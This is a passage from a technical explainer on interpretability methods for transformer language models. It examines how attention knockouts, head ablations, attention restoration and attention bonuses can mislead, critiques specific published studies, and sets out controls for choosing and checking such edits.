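| How the model uses the connection | Single-layer cuts with an effect | Forward cut takes effect on reaching | Reverse cut takes effect on reaching |
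| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only layer 5 matters | 5 | layer 5 | layer 5 |
| Either layer is enough | none | layer 20 | layer 5 |
| The model needs both | 5 and 20 | layer 5 | layer 20 |

An experimenter who made only single-layer cuts would conclude in the second case that the model does not use the connection at all.

Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, used all three kinds of cut to study compression embeddings. A compression embedding is a single learned vector, placed before the text, that makes a language model reproduce a whole passage. Putting one before the original passage lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most plausible continuation, from 61.9% to about 40%. The embedding also attracted 20–60% of the attention in some layers, so this attention was an obvious possible cause of the drop.

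The amount of attention the embedding received in a layer was a poor guide to the effect of blocking it there. Blocking it in a single early layer sharply reduced the model's ability to reproduce the passage, while HellaSwag accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. Blocking it in one of the late layers where it received the most attention had little effect on either result. In the forward cut, HellaSwag accuracy returned to normal after the first several layers. In the reverse cut, it stayed low across most of the network and recovered only when the cut reached the early layers. Results were consistent in two smaller models, Pythia-1.4B and SmolLM2-1.7B.

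This resembles the first row of the table, with a group of early layers in place of layer 5. Tarasov and colleagues conclude that the heavy late attention is a symptom of the damage, not its cause. The reverse cut supports this conclusion well, since removing the late attention did not repair the damage. The forward cut gives less clear evidence about the late layers, because blocking the embedding early changes the vectors that later layers use to compute their scores. Late attention to the embedding may therefore have fallen too, even without being blocked there.

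### Stored keys and values

When a language model generates text, it stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. An experimenter who edits attention can keep these stored vectors or recompute them. If a knockout affects only the last position, the choice makes no difference to the other positions, because earlier tokens never attend to later ones. The choice matters when the edit also affects a position in between. If "owned" can no longer attend to "Music", the keys and values of "owned" in later layers should change. Keeping the stored ones preserves information that the edit was supposed to block, as in the shortcut that Wei and colleagues tested on written reasoning.

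*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) zeroes the stored keys and values of a trigger that makes a 32-layer model switch language. When single layers were edited, layers 0 and 17 appeared critical. Zeroing only the late layers had no effect, because the trigger's information had already moved into the vector at the last position. Zeroing from layer 0 onwards removed the trigger's effect, and extending the edit to more layers did not bring it back. This looks like the third row of the table.

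Zeroing a key is different from masking a score. A zero key gives a score of 0 for every query, so the position still adds $e^0 = 1$ to the softmax denominator. If the scores of two other tokens are 2 and 1, the zeroed position receives 9% of the attention. If they are −2 and −1, it receives 67%. Its value vector is also zero, so this share of the attention contributes nothing and the head's output shrinks. Masking the score would instead redistribute this share to the other two tokens. The difference is probably small in heads where other tokens have high scores, but it could be large in other heads.

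The paper argues that once the model cannot attend to the trigger anywhere, nothing else can carry the trigger's information to the last position. This holds if the zeros are in place while the model processes the whole prompt. If the experimenter zeroed the attention entries only afterwards, the tokens between the trigger and the last position would already have stored copies of that information.

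### Removing a whole head

A knockout usually covers every head in a layer. To test a particular head, researchers often replace its output with zeros. Later layers can then recompute their attention weights, which *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) calls a full ablation, or keep their original weights, which it calls a pattern-preserving ablation. For the pattern-preserving version, researchers first run the unedited model and save all its attention weights. They then run it again with the head's output set to zero and every other head forced to use the saved weights. The edit can then affect what later heads take from each position, but not where they attend.

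The two methods can give opposite results for a head that affects where later heads attend. An induction head continues a pattern from earlier in the text. If "Professor Lind" appeared before and the current word is "Professor", it attends to "Lind" and promotes it as the next word. It can locate "Lind" only because an earlier head recorded at that position that the previous word was "Professor". After a full ablation of the earlier head, the induction head no longer attends to "Lind", so the earlier head appears essential. In a pattern-preserving ablation, the experimenter forces the induction head to keep attending to "Lind", so the prediction survives and the earlier head appears unimportant.

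Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, chose the narrower kind of edit, setting one head's attention weights to zero and keeping the original attention of all the others. They were testing whether specialised heads, including induction heads, worsen the fit between a model's predictions and human reading times. In Pythia-70M, removing the heads with the strongest induction behaviour tended to improve the fit on one set of reading data, but the results across models and datasets were mixed. Because the other heads kept their original attention, the experiment could not detect what a head contributes by changing where later heads attend. If removing a head that helps an induction head find its target had only a weak effect, that would not show that the head is irrelevant.

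Removing a whole head to test one of its functions also removes its other functions. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs encode the task that a few examples in the prompt illustrate. Removing induction heads reduced the models' ability to learn from examples, but some of those heads were also function-vector heads. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads while keeping the top 2% of function-vector heads did about as little harm as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping induction heads still did substantial harm. The harm in the first experiment therefore came mostly from removing heads with both roles, and attributing it to induction was a mistake.

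A finer cut would leave these heads in place and block only the connections that make them induction heads. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) compares the two cuts in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. It either removes the 1% or 3% of heads with the strongest induction behaviour or blocks only their induction pattern, with removal of random heads as a control. If blocking the pattern does as much harm as removing the heads, they probably mattered because of induction, but if it does much less, they were also contributing something else. Removing whole heads cannot separate these possibilities, so it is a poor test of a claim that a model relied on attention to a particular word.

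The value that replaces a removed output also matters in deep models. Geva and colleagues set the outputs of ten consecutive MLP or attention sublayers to zero at the last word of the subject. They measured what share of the resulting vector's top-scoring words were related to the subject. Removing early MLP outputs reduced this share by about 88% on average, and removing attention outputs by less than 30%. They concluded that early MLPs supply most of the facts about a subject. But setting outputs to zero, unlike replacing them with a mean over many prompts, also removes whatever those layers add for every text, so some of the 88% drop may reflect general damage rather than lost facts.

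The finding also does not hold for every model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) directly blocks the outputs of attention and the MLPs, and reports that in Qwen-based models, early attention contributes more than the MLPs to recalling facts at the last word of the subject. The paper argues that an older method of severing components left too much of attention's influence intact, which would have made attention look less important than it is.

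### When the choice of edit reverses the sign

An edit can be smaller than a head or even a connection. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, removed individual signals that one head sends to another in GPT-2 small. Their prompts took the form "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Several heads in the later layers attend from the last word to "Mary" and help predict it. One of them is head 6 in layer 9, written (9, 6).

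To find the signals, they split a head's attention score into separate terms. Let $x_i$ be the vector at the query position and $x_j$ the vector at the key position, and let the matrix $\Omega$ combine the head's query and key parameters. A singular value decomposition of $\Omega$ gives

$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top \Omega\, x_j = \sum_k \sigma_k\, (x_i^\top u_k)(v_k^\top x_j).$$

Of the 64 terms, 20 or fewer usually account for almost all of the score, and often two or three do. The signal from an earlier head is the part of its output that lies along the directions $u_k$ or $v_k$ of these few terms. Franco and Crovella removed this signal in two ways. In a global removal, they subtracted it from the earlier head's output, so every later component received less of it. In a local removal, they subtracted it only from the input to (9, 6). Both edits typically changed the length of the vector by less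 than 1%.

Global and local removal both reduced (9, 6)'s attention score for "Mary", as expected. But global removal lowered the logit of "Mary" relative to "John", while local removal raised it. Strengthening the signal locally lowered it. With local removal, the gain for "Mary" grew in proportion to the fall in the attention score, so it is unlikely to be noise.

The two results are compatible because the global edit combines the effects along many paths. Suppose that removing the signal raises the logit difference by 0.1 through (9, 6) but lowers it by 0.4 through other heads that use the same signal. The local edit then raises the logit difference by 0.1, and the global edit lowers it by 0.3.

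It is harder to explain why the model's preference for "Mary" increases when (9, 6) attends to her less. Franco and Crovella leave the cause open and suggest that this head has a different role from the others of its kind. Later components may also counteract a strong preference for one name. If less attention from (9, 6) lowers the preference for "Mary" by 0.5, and the counteracting effect shrinks by 0.6 in response, the preference rises by 0.1 overall. This would also explain why strengthening the signal reduced the preference for "Mary", but Franco and Crovella's experiments do not test it.

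Local removal is the fairer test of a claim about what head (9, 6) contributes by attending to "Mary", because global removal also changes what other heads receive. Global removal suits a claim about the signal itself. The attention score fell in both cases and could not have predicted either result.

### Compensation by later layers

Editing one layer can also change what later layers contribute. Suppose an attention layer adds 2.0 to the logit of the right answer. Removing it should lower the logit by 2.0, but if a later layer's contribution rises from 0.5 to 1.9, the logit falls by only 0.6. The removed layer looks unimportant, although it supplied 2.0 in the unedited run. Unlike redundant evidence in other tokens, which is present before the edit, this compensation occurs only after it.

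McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found this behaviour in language models. When they removed one attention layer, another compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training and so might be expected to produce such backups. They also found a second mechanism, in which late MLP layers lower the score of the word that the model currently favours most. If an edit weakens the support for that word, these layers may lower its score less, which hides part of the edit's effect even without a backup.

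Franco and Crovella cite *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) for evidence that some layers remove what earlier layers have added, so a change made by an edit may disappear before it reaches the output. In their own experiments, globally removing the signals from either of two early heads had a significant effect, and removing both had a larger one. Removing the same signals only at the inputs of the later heads they had traced had a smaller effect, and they take this as a sign of redundant paths.

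If the output hardly changes without a layer, the model did not need that layer, but it may still have used it for the original prediction, with other layers compensating once it was removed. The experimenter can check for this by measuring how much each layer adds to the answer's logit before and after the edit. Forcing later heads to keep their original attention weights stops them from compensating by attending elsewhere, but the values they pass on can still change, and MLP layers can still respond.

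Compensation is another reason a window can have a larger effect than a cut in one layer. If a later layer makes up for the loss by attending to the same word, a window that includes that layer blocks the compensation too. But cutting attention to that word, even in every layer, doesn't block compensation that draws on a different word.

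## What follows when an edit harms the model or changes nothing?

The change in a model's performance after an attention edit is not enough to show whether the model relied on the original attention. The output can stay the same despite such reliance if other evidence is redundant, later layers compensate, or the edit is too weak or moves attention in the wrong direction. Performance can also get worse because of something the edit added, rather than something it removed. Suppose a head gives 1% of its attention to the word "Tuesday" in a question about a train fare. Forcing the head to give "Tuesday" 90% may well ruin the answer, but that would not show that the model relied on "Tuesday" before the edit.

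### Harm in unfamiliar states

An edit can also do harm just by putting the model in an off-distribution state. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large this effect might be in an image classifier. Their network labelled 76.7% of ordinary test pictures correctly, but only 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. New networks trained on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.5%. Most of the information needed for the task had therefore survived the damage, but the first network could not use it. They argue that without retraining, nobody can tell whether accuracy fell because the missing pixels were informative or because the damaged pictures looked unlike the training data.

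The same doubt applies to a text classifier with shuffled attention weights. Its output layer receives a weighted sum that may be unlike any it received in training, so a wrong answer may be due more to the unfamiliar sum than to the loss of a particular word.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, reply that for one trained model, the cause of the changed prediction is clear. The experimenter replaced some features, and this changed the prediction. A model familiar with the altered input would be a different model, trained on different data.

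They still object to such tests for another reason. People expect an explanation to reflect what a model learned from its data. Suppose someone trains BERT to judge the sentiment of single words, then measures a word's importance by replacing it with a mask token. Every importance score depends on the model's output when the mask token is its only input. The mask token never appeared in the sentiment training, so that output depends largely on the model's starting point and settings, including the random seed.

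Their argument also applies to attention. Ordinary training never rewards or penalises a classifier's response to shuffled weights, so two classifiers that agree on every normal text may respond differently to shuffling. An output that stays the same after shuffling may be just as accidental as one that changes.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) covers activation patching, which copies internal states between runs. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reports from earlier research that patching often produces unfamiliar states, some of which are harmless. It also reports that unwanted interaction effects grow with the distance between the original and substituted states, and mentions a dispute over how often patching works through a normally dormant pathway. Such an edit would change the output without revealing how the model normally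 produces it.

### Does retraining solve the problem?

Hooker and colleagues use retraining to compare heatmaps. They delete the pixels a heatmap ranks highest in every training and test picture, train new networks from scratch, and measure how far accuracy falls. They concede that the heatmap was meant to explain the original network, not the retrained one. But they argue that if accuracy falls, the deleted pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy does not fall, the pixels may have been uninformative, or other pixels may contain the same information.

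*GANMEX* (2020), a paper on explaining image classifiers, notes that the method measures a series of retrained models, so it reveals more about the features in the dataset than about any one model. The same objection came up with uniform attention, where a newly trained model could do without attention weights that the original model needed.

An experiment by Hooker and colleagues shows why this matters, although they present it as support for retraining. They made artificial data with 16 features. Only four contained information about the label, and all 16 contained the same random noise. When they deleted the 12 uninformative features first, a linear model that they did not retrain lost accuracy quickly, while retrained models lost none until the informative features began to be deleted. They conclude that the test without retraining gave the wrong answer.

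But a linear model can make good use of an uninformative feature. Suppose the label depends on $z$, the disturbance is $\eta$, and there are three features:

$$x_1 = 2z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = z + \eta, \qquad x_3 = \eta.$$

A model can remove the disturbance by computing $x_1 - x_3 = 2z$. This model relies on $x_3$, even though $x_3$ contains no information about the label, and setting $x_3$ to zero leaves it with $2z + \eta$. A retrained model can compute $x_1 - x_2 = z$ instead and lose no accuracy. The linear model in the experiment very probably used the uninformative features in this way, so the test without retraining correctly showed that the model relied on them, and the test with retraining correctly showed that the label can be predicted without them.

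Retraining can also give a heatmap a good score for the wrong reason. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, altered heatmaps without using the model or the data, so the changes could not add information about how the model works. The altered heatmaps often scored better, mainly because the test favours blurry ones.

### Training a model to expect the edit

Hase and colleagues prefer to train the model to handle the edit. For every training text, they add a copy with the same label but with 50% to 95% of its tokens removed at random. The model learns how to respond to missing words, and the experimenter tests the same model that people use. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets. One way they removed a token was to mask all attention to it, so the method can cover at least one kind of attention edit.

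*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* requires this kind of preparation for any valid intervention. The paper, from the company Guide Labs, describes the company's own language model, Steerling-8B. The model was trained to fill in masked words, so replacing a word with a mask gives it a kind of input that occurred in training. Its developers can also strengthen or weaken human-readable concepts inside the model, as long as the changes stay within ranges that occurred in training.

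To meet this requirement, Guide Labs had to replace ordinary next-word training with a masking objective and label more than a trillion tokens with over 33,000 concepts. The concept parts of the model also made training slightly less efficient at every scale. Steerling-8B's average benchmark score is within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models, which used 2 to 16 times as much computation. That comparison does not separate the effect of interpretability from the effect of less computation. Most of these additions also serve the concepts, so a developer who only wanted valid word deletions could probably use fewer of them.

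Neither form of preparation helps with a model that is already trained. For a new model, a developer could make knockouts valid by blocking random connections during training. But this training would also encourage the model to learn backup routes, so blocking one connection might have little effect even if the model normally used it. The requirement is also too strict if treated as all or nothing. When Franco and Crovella removed signals between heads, the edited vector's length usually changed by less than 1%, which gives little reason to suspect that an unfamiliar state caused the result.

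### Clean attention on misspelled words

Restoring a model's normal attention can also do harm, though it looks much safer than shuffling it. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, studied language models that receive misspelled prompts. A typing error such as "meltde" for "melted" makes the tokenizer split the word into unusual tokens, which attract a disproportionate share of attention. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, swapping two letters in 10% of the words lowered the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B from 84.5% to 56.9%. Adding fillers such as "um" hardly changed it.

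If the diverted attention causes the errors, a model should make fewer of them when its attention is restored to what it would be for a correctly spelled prompt. To test this, Zhu and colleagues ran each model on the correct prompt and saved the attention scores from every head. They then ran it on the misspelled prompt, inserted the saved scores at the matching positions and recalculated the softmax. In a second condition, they restored the content by replacing the fragments' input vectors with those of the correct tokens. In a third, they restored both attention and content.

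The table shows the share of the lost accuracy that each edit recovered, with 95% intervals in brackets. A value of 100% means accuracy returned to its level on correctly spelled prompts, 0% means it stayed at its level on misspelled prompts, and a negative value means the edit lowered it further. Each condition used 100 problems per model.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3.5-9B |
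| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy lost to misspelling | 34 points | 24 points | 22 points | 14 points |
| Attention restored | −41% (−88 to −8) | −25% (−87 to +10) | −59% (−164 to −3) | −164% (−625 to −64) |
| Content restored | +56% (+24 to +88) | +25% (−8 to +56) | −27% (−100 to +15) | +21% (−100 to +83) |
| Both restored | +71% (+41 to +103) | +54% (+17 to +94) | +45% (+9 to +79) | −50% (−300 to +18) |

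Restoring attention alone reduced the four models' correct answers by a further 14, 6, 13 and 23 out of 100. The percentages for Qwen look extreme because its accuracy had fallen by only 14 points, so each problem counts for about 7% of that drop. All the intervals are wide, and the results come from one task and one rate of misspelling.

### Why attention and content have no separate effects here

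In all four models, restoring both recovered more than the sum of the two separate effects, and the interval for the difference was above zero. An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. In a correctly spelled problem, early layers copy a number to the position after it, and a later head gives that position 0.9 of its attention and the number itself 0.1. When the number is misspelled, the copying fails and the head splits its attention equally between the two. As evidence for the right answer, the number's own position has a value of 2 in either case, while the position after it has a value of 5 if the copying worked and −1 if it failed.

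| Attention | Misspelled content | Clean content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From the misspelled prompt (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| From the clean prompt (0.1, 0.9) | −0.7 | 4.7 |

Clean attention reduces the evidence if the content is misspelled and increases it if the content is clean. Nobody can say whether clean attention is better without saying which content it applies to. If $\alpha$ and $v$ are the weights and values for the misspelled prompt, and $\Delta\alpha$ and $\Delta v$ are the changes that restore them, the head's output becomes

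$$(\alpha + \Delta\alpha)\cdot(v + \Delta v) = \alpha\cdot v + \Delta\alpha\cdot v + \alpha\cdot\Delta v + \Delta\alpha\cdot\Delta v.$$

The last term is 2.4 in the example. It appears only when both change, so we cannot credit it to either one.

Zhu and colleagues instead attribute the harm to clean attention directing the model to corrupted positions, where it picks up the wrong content. But they also found that restoring clean attention lowered the average share of attention on the fragments from 0.121 to 0.089. If their explanation is right, it must apply to particular heads whose attention to the fragments rose. Alternatively, the model may need extra attention on the fragments to piece the word back together, and the clean pattern removes it.

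Some of the harm may also come from the edit itself. A perfect restoration of both attention and content would recreate the clean run and recover 100%. Accuracy returned to normal in all four models when Zhu and colleagues gave them the exact tokens of the correct words, but editing both attention and content fell short of 100% by 29, 46, 55 and 150 percentage points. These shortfalls are about as large as the harm from restoring attention alone, so flaws in the editing procedure could account for much of that harm.

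The edits are probably imperfect in several ways. The combined edit keeps the length of the misspelled prompt, so a word that split into two fragments appears twice in a row. Qwen3.5-9B also has layers that don't use ordinary attention, and restoring attention scores cannot repair these. Zhu and colleagues present the content condition as clean content under corrupted attention, but they describe no step that holds the attention at its corrupted values. Without such a step, a model given clean input vectors would compute mostly clean attention.

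They also exaggerate in saying that correcting either part alone leaves accuracy no higher than on misspelled prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, restoring content alone recovered 56% of the lost accuracy, and adding clean attention brought only five more correct answers.

Zhu and colleagues provide clearer evidence about diverted attention with an experiment that leaves the model unedited. They took mathematics problems with an irrelevant sentence inserted and misspelled words in either that sentence or the relevant text. Fragments of the misspelled words drew attention in both cases, but accuracy fell by 21.0 points when the misspellings were in the relevant text and by only 2.5 points when they were in the irrelevant sentence. Losing some attention to fragments therefore does little harm by itself on these problems.

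### One term in the formula

Small details of the restoration had a large effect on the attention it produced. Suppose a correct word receives 0.10 of a head's attention, and its misspelled version splits into three fragments. The obvious method is to copy the word's score to each fragment. But the softmax then counts the word three times, and its share rises to $0.3/(0.3+0.9) = 0.25$. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the logarithm of the number of fragments $K$ from each copied score $s$:

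$$K \cdot e^{s - \ln K} = K \cdot \frac{e^s}{K} = e^s.$$

With the correction, the fragments receive the same total as the original word. The average share of attention on misspelled fragments was 0.145 without the correction and 0.089 with it. The corresponding share was 0.079 in the clean run and 0.121 in the unedited misspelled run. Leaving out the correction would therefore have worsened the diversion of attention that the experiment was meant to undo. The code would still have run normally, with every set of weights summing to 1.

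### An edit that may have weakened all attention

Zhu and colleagues also tried to suppress attention to unusual tokens in Llama-3.1-8B. They measured the distance $s_j$ between each token's hidden state and the average hidden state, then changed the weights to

$$\tilde A_{ij} = A_{ij}\,\sigma(-\lambda s_j),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\lambda$ was 0.5 or 0.9. Accuracy fell by up to 31 percentage points on GSM8K, with 200 examples. They conclude that the model depends on attention to the misspelled fragments.

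The formula as written does not support this conclusion. A distance cannot be negative, so the multiplier is at most one half for every token, including correctly spelled ones. Neither the formula nor its description includes renormalisation. If the code also omitted it, the weights summed to at most one half, and perhaps to much less. A token at a distance of 10 has a multiplier of only 0.0067 when $\lambda$ is 0.5, so if most tokens were that far from the average, the edit would have removed nearly all attention. Accuracy would then collapse whether or not the prompt had any spelling errors. With renormalisation, only the differences between tokens would matter. The edit would multiply the attention on a token at a distance of 12, relative to one at a distance of 10, by about 0.37.

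A related edit gives some reason for suspicion, because accuracy fell by only 1 to 4 points when the researchers shifted attention away from tokens with unusual hidden states in a separate test. That test used reading and commonsense questions, with 100 examples each, so the smaller loss may partly reflect the tasks. Running the suppression on correctly spelled prompts would show how much of the harm is unrelated to misspelling.

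### More attention and almost no effect

By contrast, Dangal and Shakya found little net effect in most models when they added a bonus of 0.1, 0.5, 1 or 2 to the attention scores for function words. They were testing whether these words relay information from earlier text. If so, giving them more attention should help a model predict words that depend on distant context.

Dangal and Shakya tested GPT-2 on ten random samples of 100 texts, and the largest improvement at any distance was 0.33 percentage points. They tested OPT-1.3B on five samples of 50. Its results improved by up to 2.82 points when the relevant context was near and worsened by up to 1.53 points when it was farther away. The average change was close to zero, but this may be because opposite effects cancelled out. However, the study covered many distances and bonus sizes, so a few results like these could also arise by chance.

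Each LLaMA model had only two samples, so if the researchers compared sample averages as they did in other experiments, a difference would have to be nearly 13 times its standard error to be significant at the usual threshold. LLaMA-3.2-3B showed its largest loss, 5.03 points, with the smallest bonus. A real effect would normally grow with the bonus, so this loss looks more like noise.

### How far did attention really move?

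A bonus of 2 multiplies the odds of a function word against any word without the bonus by $e^2 \approx 7.4$. If only one word received the bonus, its weight in LLaMA-3.2-1B would rise from 0.0112 to about 0.077, but the measured weight rose only to 0.0139. In a single head, the rise can be this small only if the words with the bonus already hold about 78% of the attention. The bonus would then cut the share of all other words from 22% to about 4%. If the edit had no effect in such a head, that would be stronger evidence about the other words than about function words, because the attention to function words could hardly increase.

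The figures may also come from a flawed check. The starting values nearly match the average attention to any word five tokens back in the paper's first experiment (0.0113 in OPT-1.3B and 0.0110 in LLaMA-3.2-1B). This could be a coincidence, or the check may have averaged over all words. If so, it mixed the gains of function words with the losses of other words, and we do not know how much attention the function words gained.

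Dangal and Shakya did not check the rise at the longer distances, where they suggest that an attention sink might have absorbed the bonus. A sink can do this only if it also receives the bonus, for example if the first token is "The". Otherwise, the bonus still multiplies the weight of every function word relative to the sink.

### What a test in one direction can rule out

Dangal and Shakya's conclusion contrasts what function words' hidden states compute with the attention those words receive. These are not alternatives, because in a transformer a word's hidden state can affect other positions only if they attend to it. They also write that the bonus raises attention to positions whose hidden states are already fixed. But they applied it in every layer, so it also changed what the function words gathered from other words, and therefore changed their hidden states.

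Dangal and Shakya's second argument compares models on a memory test. Each prompt gave facts about four people with invented names, and the model had to rank the right name above the other three. With the fact 80 tokens back, OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84% of 200 trials and LLaMA-3.2-1B in 58.5%. The decline of attention with distance would predict this order, because attention had fallen by 82% in OPT and by 90% in LLaMA, but they write that the result is the opposite of what the decline would predict. GPT-2, where attention had fallen by 92%, succeeded in only 10% of trials. Three models are too few to establish a link, but these results give no evidence against one.

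The bonus experiment has a more basic limit. It only increased attention, and a model can depend completely on attention to a word without benefiting from more of it. Suppose a later layer needs a signal of at least 1 to produce the right answer, and a function word has a value of 4. With an attention weight of 0.5, the signal is 2. Raising the weight to 0.6 increases the signal to 2.4 but doesn't change the answer, while removing the attention reduces the signal to zero and the model no longer produces the right answer.

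The experiment is reasonable evidence that a uniform bonus of up to 2 does not help GPT-2 much, but it cannot show that GPT-2 does not rely on the attention it already gives to function words. Testing that would require lowering this attention with a negative bonus or a knockout, and Dangal and Shakya tried neither.

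## How should an edit be chosen and checked?

A fair test of a claim about attention uses an edit that could disprove the claim. The table below pairs common claims with edits that can test them.

| Claim | Edit | Assumption | Result that counts against the claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The word mattered | Remove or replace the word in the input | The changed text is still an ordinary input | The output stays the same, even without other words that carry the same evidence |
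| Positions with larger weights affect this output more | Delete one position at a time and renormalise | Sharing out the freed weight does not distort the comparison | Positions with small weights have equally large effects |
| The output would have differed if the model had attended elsewhere | Search for adversarial weights | The model could have produced those weights | Very different weights give the same output |
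| The task needs learned attention | Train a new model with uniform attention | Training works equally well for both models | The new model is just as accurate |
| This model needs attention that adapts to the text | Impose average patterns | Positions correspond from one text to the next | Performance stays the same |
| The model used a particular connection | Knock out that connection and, separately, control connections | The redistributed weight does not cause the effect | The effect is no larger than for the controls |
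| Diverted attention caused an error | Restore the normal weights | The restored weights suit the rest of the model's state | The error remains |

The claim "the model attended to this word" could match several of these rows, so an experimenter should begin by writing down the full claim, including the heads, layers, query positions and output it concerns. Even then, a null result in the knockout row is only weak evidence, because other parts of the model may duplicate what was removed or compensate for its loss.

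### Did the edit work?

*Deneb-Vritra* gives a useful example of how to check an edit. It studies Laya, an encoder that answers multiple-choice questions. Each option has a name, a description and a marker token from which the model computes the option's score. The researchers moved each name onto another option's description. In 66.9% of 320 questions, a fine-tuned version of Laya then chose the option with the right name and the wrong description. The researchers called this the name shortcut and looked for the connections that produce it.

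Code that edits attention usually replaces the model's own attention function, so it can change the output even without an edit. The researchers ran their code without an edit on 48 questions. The scores were within 0.00006 of the original model's, and every answer was the same. They also confirmed that each set of attention weights summed to 1.

An experimenter also needs to measure how far the edit moved its target, because if a weak edit has no effect, that shows little. In one experiment, *Deneb-Vritra* removed the direction in the marker vectors that a classifier could use to tell which option had the right name. The shortcut did not change, but the edit had moved the score gap between the competing options by only 0.11 on average, compared with 0.20 for a random direction, and the gap's standard deviation across questions was 18.0. The paper rightly drew no conclusion from this result.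 For an attention edit, the equivalent check is to report the weight on the target before and after the edit, in the same heads and at the same distances as the main result.

### What should the effect be compared with?

Blocking attention from each marker to its own option's name in layers 14 to 17 of 28 reduced the shortcut from 66.9% to 16.2%, while accuracy on the original questions went from 90.3% to 90.0%. Blocking attention from the markers to the question, the text or the other options changed the shortcut by at most 5.9 points in any four-layer window. Blocking attention to the question was probably a larger edit than blocking attention to the name, since the question received about 27% of the markers' attention in the middle layers and the name received about 12% in the layers where it received most. General damage to the model therefore probably doesn't explain the drop in the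 shortcut.

For edits to whole heads, researchers often use random heads as controls. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* selected five heads in GPT-2 small that matter for a copying task. Removing them had an average effect of 0.412 in natural-log units, compared with 0.029 for random sets and 0.051 for random sets from the same layers. None of 1,000 random sets did as much harm. But the selected heads' effect on copying exceeded their effect on arithmetic by only 0.139, which is within the middle 90% of differences for random sets (−0.130 to 0.163). The heads clearly matter, but they may not be specific to copying.

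One random set is not enough. In *Inherited Heads* (2026), researchers steered an audio language model with five random sets of 29 heads, all matched by layer, and the accuracy ranged from 0.008 to 0.650. With the worst set as the control, almost any selected heads would look impressive. With $R$ random sets, of which $k$ have an effect at least as large as the selected heads', a standard estimate of the p-value is

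$$p = \frac{1+k}{1+R},$$

a formula that *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) also uses. Even if no random set matches the effect, 20 sets cannot give a p-value below 0.048, while 100 sets can reach 0.01.

Control heads should also pay as much attention to the target as the selected heads do, because blocking a connection that carries no attention does nothing. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) drew random control heads from the same layer. A second control also required them to come from the same fifth of heads, ranked by attention to the image. The main effects remained after this extra matching. One set of heads beat all 20 attention-matched sets but not all of the sets matched only by layer, so matching on attention does not always make a test harder to pass.

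Measurements that motivate an edit need a baseline too. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (2026) measures how closely a head's output resembles the value vector at its own position, and compares this with its resemblance to the value vector at a randomly chosen earlier position. The comparison is needed because the output will resemble any of the value vectors if they all point in similar directions.

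### Predictions, repeats and a second method

Experimenters can easily explain an effect in either direction once they have seen it, so they should predict the direction first. *Deneb-Vritra* records 12 predictions, nine of which failed. The researchers expected that blocking attention to the names in layers 0 to 7 would cut the shortcut by at least 15 points, but it cut it by at most 0.6. This does not undermine the effect in layers 14 to 17, but they found that location by looking at the results, so it needed a test on other data. They had chosen components using two types of question and kept two more for testing. On the two held-out types, the knockout reduced the shortcut from 75.0% to 19.4%.

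Repeating the training shows which differences are too small to interpret. On all 951 questions, the shortcut rate was 52.7% in the released version of Laya and 58.8% in the fine-tuned one, and the paper concludes that fine-tuning slightly strengthened the shortcut. But four fine-tuning runs with different seeds gave rates from 47.8% to 58.8%, so this conclusion depends on which run the researchers chose.

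A second method is most useful if it makes different assumptions from the first. A knockout redistributes attention, while patching leaves every connection open. The researchers copied the marker vectors from the original question into the run with swapped names. Patching before layer 13 repaired almost none of the damage, because the markers then picked up information from the wrong names. Patching from layer 16 onward repaired more than half of it, which fits the knockout result well.

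Attention itself was a less reliable guide to the effect of an edit. Across layers, attention to the names had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the effect of blocking that attention, although this figure comes from only 13 overlapping windows. Across the 448 heads, attention to the names had a correlation of 0.01 with the effect of removing the head.

### A worked example: cultural binding heads

Floro and Benedetto (2026), in *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models*, looked for heads that connect a cultural item with the group associated with it. In one of their questions, a festival needs a speaker on Feng Shui and can choose a Chinese person, an equally experienced Caucasian American, or either. The right answer in their benchmark is the Chinese person, but for neutral topics, such as cryptocurrency trading, it is "either".

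They built 847 pairs of prompts about 66 items. The matched prompt offers the associated identity and an unassociated one. In the mismatched prompt, another unassociated identity replaces the associated one. Each prompt receives a score for how strongly the model favours equal treatment:

$$S = \ln\frac{P(\text{either})}{P(a)+P(b)}, \qquad \Delta S = S_{\text{matched}} - S_{\text{mismatched}}.$$

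If the probability of "either" is 0.80 in the matched prompt and 0.95 in the mismatched one, the scores are 1.39 and 2.94, and $\Delta S$ is about −1.6. The binding strength is the absolute value of the average $\Delta S$.

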